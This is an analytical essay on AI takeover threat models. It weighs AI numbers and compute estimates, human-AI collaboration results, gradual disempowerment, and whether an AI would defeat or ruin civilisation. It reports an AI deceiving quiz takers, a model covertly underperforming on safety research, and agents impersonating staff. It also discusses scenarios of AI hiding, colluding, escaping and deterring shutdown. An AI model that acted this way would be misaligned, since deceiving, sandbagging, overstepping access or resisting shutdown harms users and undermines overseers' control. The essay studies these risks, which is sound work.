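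The quiz takers lost money because Claude had deceived them about the facts, not because they had been persuaded to accept a loss knowingly. The stakes were small, and the human persuaders were not trained negotiators or teams. The result does not refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. But an AI seeking power would not need to persuade people to harm themselves knowingly if it could convince them they were acting in their own interests.

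### When people add something and when they get in the way

Whether people gain from working with AI depends on whether they know when to trust it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In some cases, though, the combination did better than either.

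| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the hotel task, people overruled the AI so often when it was right that they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. In the bird task, they knew enough to correct its mistakes and to learn from it when they were unsure. Across the experiments, combinations of people and AI tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. The combinations also did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions.

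Almost all these experiments used AI from 2023 or earlier, but newer research has found the same difficulty. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems. Language models alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35%, which was no better than people without them. Users often left out important details and did not always pick the right suggestion from the models' replies.

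Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used a formula to combine diagnoses from doctors and five language models on more than 2,000 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models made different mistakes and one often gave the right diagnosis when the other did not.

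That benefit may shrink as AI improves. For some years after Deep Blue, a strong player with a chess program could beat the program alone, but by about 2013 the human no longer added anything. If AI makes few mistakes that people can recognise, human advice will more often spoil a good answer than correct a bad one. People could still benefit by letting AI do the work while keeping control of its purpose. All such help depends on the AI being reliable. OpenAI (November 2026) found in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models sometimes did worse work without saying so.

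Narayanan and Kapoor have since put more weight on the distinction between tasks with verifiable answers and more open-ended ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026 with Rishi Bommasani, they see a growing gap between the two. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects.

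This position fits the results of 2026 better than the claim that AI cannot be cleverer than people using it. Programming contests, FrontierMath and Lean proofs have clear tests of success, and AI has improved at them extremely fast. Diagnosis, forecasting and persuasion involve more uncertainty or more interaction with people, and AI has a smaller lead in them or none.

### From solving problems to gaining power

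In each of these contests, people chose the problem, supplied the computers and decided what counted as success. The opponents could not refuse to play or switch the AI off halfway through. Alpöge and Anthropic also decided when to announce the Riemann proof. An AI trying to take control would have to find its own opportunities, while people and other AI systems might try to stop it.

A great intellectual achievement may also have no practical use. OpenAI's algorithm overturned a central assumption of computer science, but it will not help anyone schedule flights or break a code. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm does nothing cleverer than try every combination unless a problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could hold such a problem, because the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms.

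Williams suggests that AI might be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky is more worried. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI.

Some of those testable skills lead more directly to power than number theory does. A hacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked, so an AI can practise hacking much as it practises programming. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether AI can exploit software flaws. An AI with this skill could gain access that nobody had granted it.

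Keeping that access would be a different task from gaining it. An AI that broke into a bank or a power company might do enormous damage in an hour, but the staff could disconnect machines, cancel passwords and call the police. To keep control, the AI would have to stay hidden, or keep people or machines following its instructions after somebody noticed. Programming contests and mathematical proofs don't test whether an AI can do either.

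## Whether AI would have to defeat human institutions at all

The more capable side might not win a contest between AI and humans, and there might be no contest. AI systems no cleverer than people might win through greater numbers, and very clever ones might lose because nobody let them into positions of power. People might also hand over control gradually without any contest, or an AI might wreck a civilisation that it could not run. In these cases, it may matter less whether AI surpasses a person, a firm or a whole civilisation.

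### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky asks whether AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone on Earth without being cleverer than they are. He imagines AI that can do whatever a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Training such a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so whoever trained the first one could immediately run a great many. He measures computing work in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation:

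1. Suppose that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 FLOP. Karnofsky has a date of around 2036 in mind.
2. Suppose that each copy needs 10^14 FLOP per second to run.
3. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.
4. A year has about 32 million seconds, so this is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year.

That is about 6% of the world's five billion people of working age. Karnofsky regards it as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each. He compares them to a planet with about as many people as Earth, all highly skilled and trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. People would have good reason to worry about such a planet even if it had no geniuses.

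Real systems now provide a rough check on these numbers. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, one two-thousandth of what Karnofsky assumed. If each copy needed as much compute as he supposed, that would be enough to run only about 160,000 copies for a year.

But current models often need much less computing to run. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 uses between 100 billion and 600 billion FLOP for each token, or piece of a word. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. GPT-5 may need more, since it typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day's work would take up to eight million. On these figures, the computing that trained Grok 4 could do between 400,000 and 80 million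 years of human work, at 250 working days a year. This is only a rough estimate, because it combines the computing used to train one company's model with the computing another company's model needs to run.

Epoch AI also estimated more directly that OpenAI could deploy about seven million "digital workers", more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, though the true figure could be anywhere from 400,000 to 300 million. It based this on the chips OpenAI was using to run its models, equivalent to about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100s, which produced around 19 trillion tokens a day.

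OpenAI has grown since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025 and used roughly half its computing power that year to run models for customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were in operation worldwide. The last two rows of the table scale up the estimate of seven million in proportion.

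| Computing power | Human-level workers it could supply for a year |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky's training run, around 2036 | 300 million |
| Grok 4's training run | 400,000 to 80 million |
| OpenAI's chips for running models, autumn 2025 | 7 million |
| OpenAI's chips for running models, end of 2025 | 13 million |
| All AI chips in operation, end of 2025 | 230 million |

The last figure is close to Karnofsky's and comes ten years before his date. However, Epoch AI's digital workers can do only the tasks that AI can already do, and GPT-5 could not match a person at everything else, however much computing power it had. The estimates therefore suggest that the world already has enough chips for a very large AI workforce, but they don't show that such a workforce exists.

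AI could have an advantage in speed as well as numbers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Together, the copies would do as much thinking in a year as one person would in about 50 million years, though physical work would not speed up to match.

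### Would they act together?

Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep designing AI systems that coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity. He leaves why AI systems might do this for later essays. His argument therefore shows what these systems might be able to do, but doesn't estimate how likely they are to try.

One objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system could overpower all the others. Karnofsky replies that this would not help if AI systems had different goals from people and were willing to work together, because only the combined strength of each side would then matter. He is right, but he assumes that the systems would cooperate, which is the point in dispute.

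The distribution of computing power shows how much depends on this assumption. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably used less than half. If one company's AI turned against people and all the others remained loyal, it would be a small minority of the world's AI. If every company's AI joined it, people would lose their best tools when they most needed them, even though the total number of AI systems would be the same.

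Copies of one model might cooperate more easily than people do, because they had the same training. But an AI isn't plotting while it does its owner's work. Grace says the threat depends on how much AI labour goes towards the systems' own goals and how much of that goes towards seizing power, and that both amounts might be small. Karnofsky expects that hostile systems would mostly behave well while they waited for a good opportunity. He compares them to people under a government they hate, who may avoid hopeless uprisings for years and then revolt all at once.

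Even if Karnofsky is right, the size of human civilisation still matters. In his argument, no single AI has to surpass a person, but the AI population has to rival humanity in numbers and resources. He therefore describes how AI could reach the higher standard.

### Rights and positions that people could withhold

A large, united population of AI systems would still need a way to turn its work into power. Grace points out that how much people can do depends on whether they have a job, a salary or citizenship, whether others listen to them, and whether they are president. Humans could deny AI most of these things. For example, employees can save their wages and use them to gain influence, but an AI doesn't need wages to motivate it, so the money it makes will probably go to its owner.

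Grace doubts that greater intelligence must eventually outweigh advantages such as money, allies and social standing. Elephants are much cleverer than gnats but do not rule them. AI also has a disadvantage as an employee. People cannot be sure what it wants, so they may give a sensitive job to a person with simpler tools even if an AI would do it equally well. She imagines a future with many capable AI systems that own nothing, cannot vote and have little influence, because everyone knows they want power for pointless ends. The main danger in that world is that these very persuasive systems might convince people that they are an oppressed minority who deserve more rights.

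By 2026, people had given AI a great deal of practical access but no formal rights. An AI agent cannot vote or own a house, but many companies let agents read internal documents, change software and run programs on their computers. Agents need this kind of access to do work such as repairing a company's code. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, as demand for AI surged, particularly for coding and agents.

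Each company decides for itself how much access to grant AI systems, and one that is much stricter than its competitors may lose business to them. This makes people less likely to withhold access in the way Grace describes, unless laws or insurers require them to.

An AI might also obtain access that nobody meant to give it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists three events in October 2026 in which agents probed its website and impersonated staff. The agents reached no private data, but they had evidently gone beyond what the site's owners allowed. Karnofsky notes that anyone can rent computers online without appearing in person. An AI could do this by posing as a customer or finding a person to sign the contract, so its lack of legal rights would hardly matter.

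Grace still identifies a real advantage for people, which is that they can revoke most of AI's access. A company can cancel an agent's password in seconds, and the agent has no savings or citizenship to fall back on. But this protects the company only while it can manage without the agent. If the company has dismissed everyone who used to do the work, switching off the agent may mean closing the business.

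### Losing control without a contest

Jan Kulveit, who disputed Pope's account of human evolution, sees a wider danger in this kind of dependence. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, he and his colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to take part in them. If AI replaced human work in all three, people could permanently lose control even if no AI ever tried to seize it.

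*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticises this idea in detail, taking the economy, culture and the state in turn. The essay finds the loss of control convincing only if AI has harmful aims of its own, or if a few people end up with the power that everyone else has lost.

Companies pay people because they need their labour, and how people spend their wages helps determine what companies produce. If AI became cheaper and better than people, companies would replace their workers first, then the managers who decide what to buy and build. Any company that refused would fall behind. The economy could keep growing while people had less and less influence over what it produced.

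The essay replies that people would lose their wages but not necessarily their income, because they would still own the companies, land and machines. If AI systems earned nothing, all the profits would go to human owners. If they earned wages, developers could create so many of them that competition would push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. The essay concedes that only a small fraction of people own much capital, so economic power would become very concentrated. This argument depends on AI managing the owners' investments faithfully.

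**Culture.** In the past, a society whose ideas made its people unproductive tended to become poorer and weaker, which limited how far those ideas could spread. If AI did the work, a society could prosper with a culture that was bad for the humans in it. AI would also produce much of what people read and watch, and might learn to exploit their psychological weaknesses.

The essay counters that people would still decide what to consume as long as they had money. Those whom AI exploited would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were flourishing. This may overestimate how quickly people learn from visible harm. Smoking remained common for decades after doctors showed that it kills people, and the damage from a manipulative AI companion might be much harder to recognise.

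**The state.** Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which gives citizens some bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state with little need for its citizens' labour would have less reason to represent them. It could also use AI to influence what people think and do, making it harder for them to organise against it. Politicians might come to rely on AI to draft laws, advise on them and carry them out.

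According to the essay, this explains how ordinary citizens could lose power but not why presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose theirs. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so their leaders would need agreement from only a few others to slow down. If AI reliably did what its users wanted, they could also ask it whether they were about to lose control. By the essay's rough guess, everyone losing power despite such reliable AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

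Whether this is AI dominance, as defined here, depends partly on whether the few remain in charge. If a thousand people owned and directed the AI that ran the world, humans would still make the decisions, but nearly everyone would have lost any say in them, and most people might find little comfort in the difference.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the three processes could reinforce one another. Economic power influences politics and culture, and culture affects how people vote and spend. The essay's author tries to construct the strongest version of this argument and finds it more convincing than expected. In this version, about 20 leading developers compete across several parts of the world, and their customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term dangers. People who insist on honest AI use less of it and start fewer AI companies, so they control a shrinking share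 of the economy. Others adopt beliefs that justify letting AI pursue its own preferences. People eventually control very little, even though no AI plans to take over.

This depends on AI staying slightly untrustworthy for years without anyone correcting it. The essay suggests that this may not last, because people would use millions of AI systems to make AI more reliable. Those systems would probably make progress if they were fairly trustworthy. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. The essay also objects to treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss, because a reliable AI might be less selfish and more competent than the officials it replaced, and could help people get more of what they want.

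### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse, and treat people as onlookers who never organise against it. People respond to new technology according to how they expect it to affect them, and their responses can change how it develops. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded protection from AI during their 2023 strike. Jedlička adds that many people whose jobs AI now threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were.

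He also doubts that AI will spread evenly enough to disempower people everywhere. The European Union has stricter rules and more protection for workers than the United States, while the Chinese government can control how companies use AI and what people say about it. If one country suffered badly, others would have a warning.

His historical examples are only partly encouraging, since he accepts that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. A strike also works only if the employer needs the strikers. Screenwriters could pressure studios in 2023 because the studios could not make films without them, but workers whom AI had already replaced would have no labour to withhold. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, before people lose the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues describe. According to Jedlička, their paper assumes that AI-equipped security forces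 would prevent a later revolution.

AI would have human defenders too. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists": the owners and employees of AI companies, and others whose living depends on the technology. Like the local allies of the Spanish conquerors, they would have good reasons of their own to help. The conflict he predicts might slow AI down, but it would be between groups of humans, and the more cautious group might lose.

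### Ruining a civilisation instead of running it

Destroying something can be much easier than building or running it, so an AI that could never manage an economy might still find a weakness that let it do terrible damage to one. Grace notes that people who expect AI to seek total control often assume that it could get rid of humanity fairly easily and would be better placed than any person to survive the end of civilisation. She agrees that this is probably easier for an AI than for a human with the same ambition, but asks whether it is so much easier that it would be a sensible way to pursue most goals, when for humans it would be absurd.

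It is uncertain how hard it would be for AI to make civilisation collapse. Karnofsky considers civilisation fairly robust, since it survived two world wars without seeming to come close to collapse. He worries more about AI than about a disaster such as an earthquake, because AI could plan and develop new technology in response to people's defences.

The main reply is that an AI that wiped people out would usually destroy its own means of survival. A data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $35 billion and can draw about 1.1 gigawatts, enough for more than 800,000 American homes. The centre needs power stations, cooling equipment and spare parts, which depend on mines, factories and people who know how to run them. In 2026, worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching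 $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output, according to Epoch AI. An AI that wiped out the people who do this work would probably lose its electricity long before its chips wore out.

This gives an AI that wants to go on existing a strong reason to keep human industry running. But robots that could operate mines, power stations and chip factories would gradually remove its dependence on humans. An AI might also overestimate how well it could manage without them, or pursue a goal that did not require it to survive. And humans who wanted to cause destruction might use AI to help, whatever happened to the AI afterwards.

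An AI could also gain power from a destructive capability it never used. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems with a secure base and enough destructive capability might deter people from attacking them, as many fairly small countries deter larger ones today. This would protect them from being switched off, but it would not by itself let them govern people, just as being able to deter an invasion doesn't let a small country govern its neighbours. Destruction alone would not amount to AI dominance either, since an AI could ruin civilisation and then stop working, leaving nobody in control of what was left.

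### What still depends on the yardstick

The level AI must reach affects how much time people have. Suppose AI systems were as capable as people at everything but needed a workforce of a certain size before they could take control. The table starts from the estimates for the end of 2025. It assumes that the world's AI computing power triples each year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, while OpenAI's quadruples.

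| Workers needed | All the world's AI | OpenAI's AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million (1% of people of working age) | Already enough | 1 year |
| 500 million (10%) | 0.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 5 billion (100%) | 2.8 years | 4.3 years |

Growth could easily be slower. Epoch AI says that leading developers may soon be using most of the world's AI chips, after which they could keep quadrupling their computing power only if AI greatly accelerated the economy. More efficient software would speed growth up by letting the same chips run more AI workers. Still, the calculation shows that the choice of yardstick can make a difference of several years. There might be no delay if a single AI slightly cleverer than the best human were enough.

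The standard AI would have to meet also affects which defences are worth having. If one system could take control alone, the safety of the most advanced developer's best model would matter most. If control required hundreds of millions of AI systems from rival companies to work together, people would also be safer if those systems differed and would report each other's misconduct.

Keeping the number of AI systems small would not necessarily prevent a takeover. Karnofsky considers a world where people deliberately run very few human-level AI systems and use most computers for other things. A single AI that escaped could copy itself onto some of those computers, earn money and rent more. If it had to rival civilisation before it could win, it would need time to grow, and people would have a chance to find it.

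Finally, the standard determines how much warning we get. AI beating experts in every test would be an early warning if AI must rival a whole civilisation, but would mean the danger had already arrived if surpassing the best individuals is enough. Large numbers of AI workers are also hard to hide completely, because they need chips and electricity. Epoch AI already tracks big data centres through satellite images and building permits. It is harder to see what the computers are doing, and Karnofsky suggests that AI systems might appear to be working for a company while using its machines for themselves.

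Gradual replacement would give people the most time but perhaps the least obvious warning. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* presents the slow pace as a reason for optimism, because people could study the problem as it developed and use AI to help them solve it. But there may never be a day when it is clear that a country has given up too much. People could watch for this by measuring how much of the work they still do, how much of the income they receive, and whether they could run essential services if they had to switch the AI off. These measures would be more useful than tests of how clever AI is, which would not reveal the problem.
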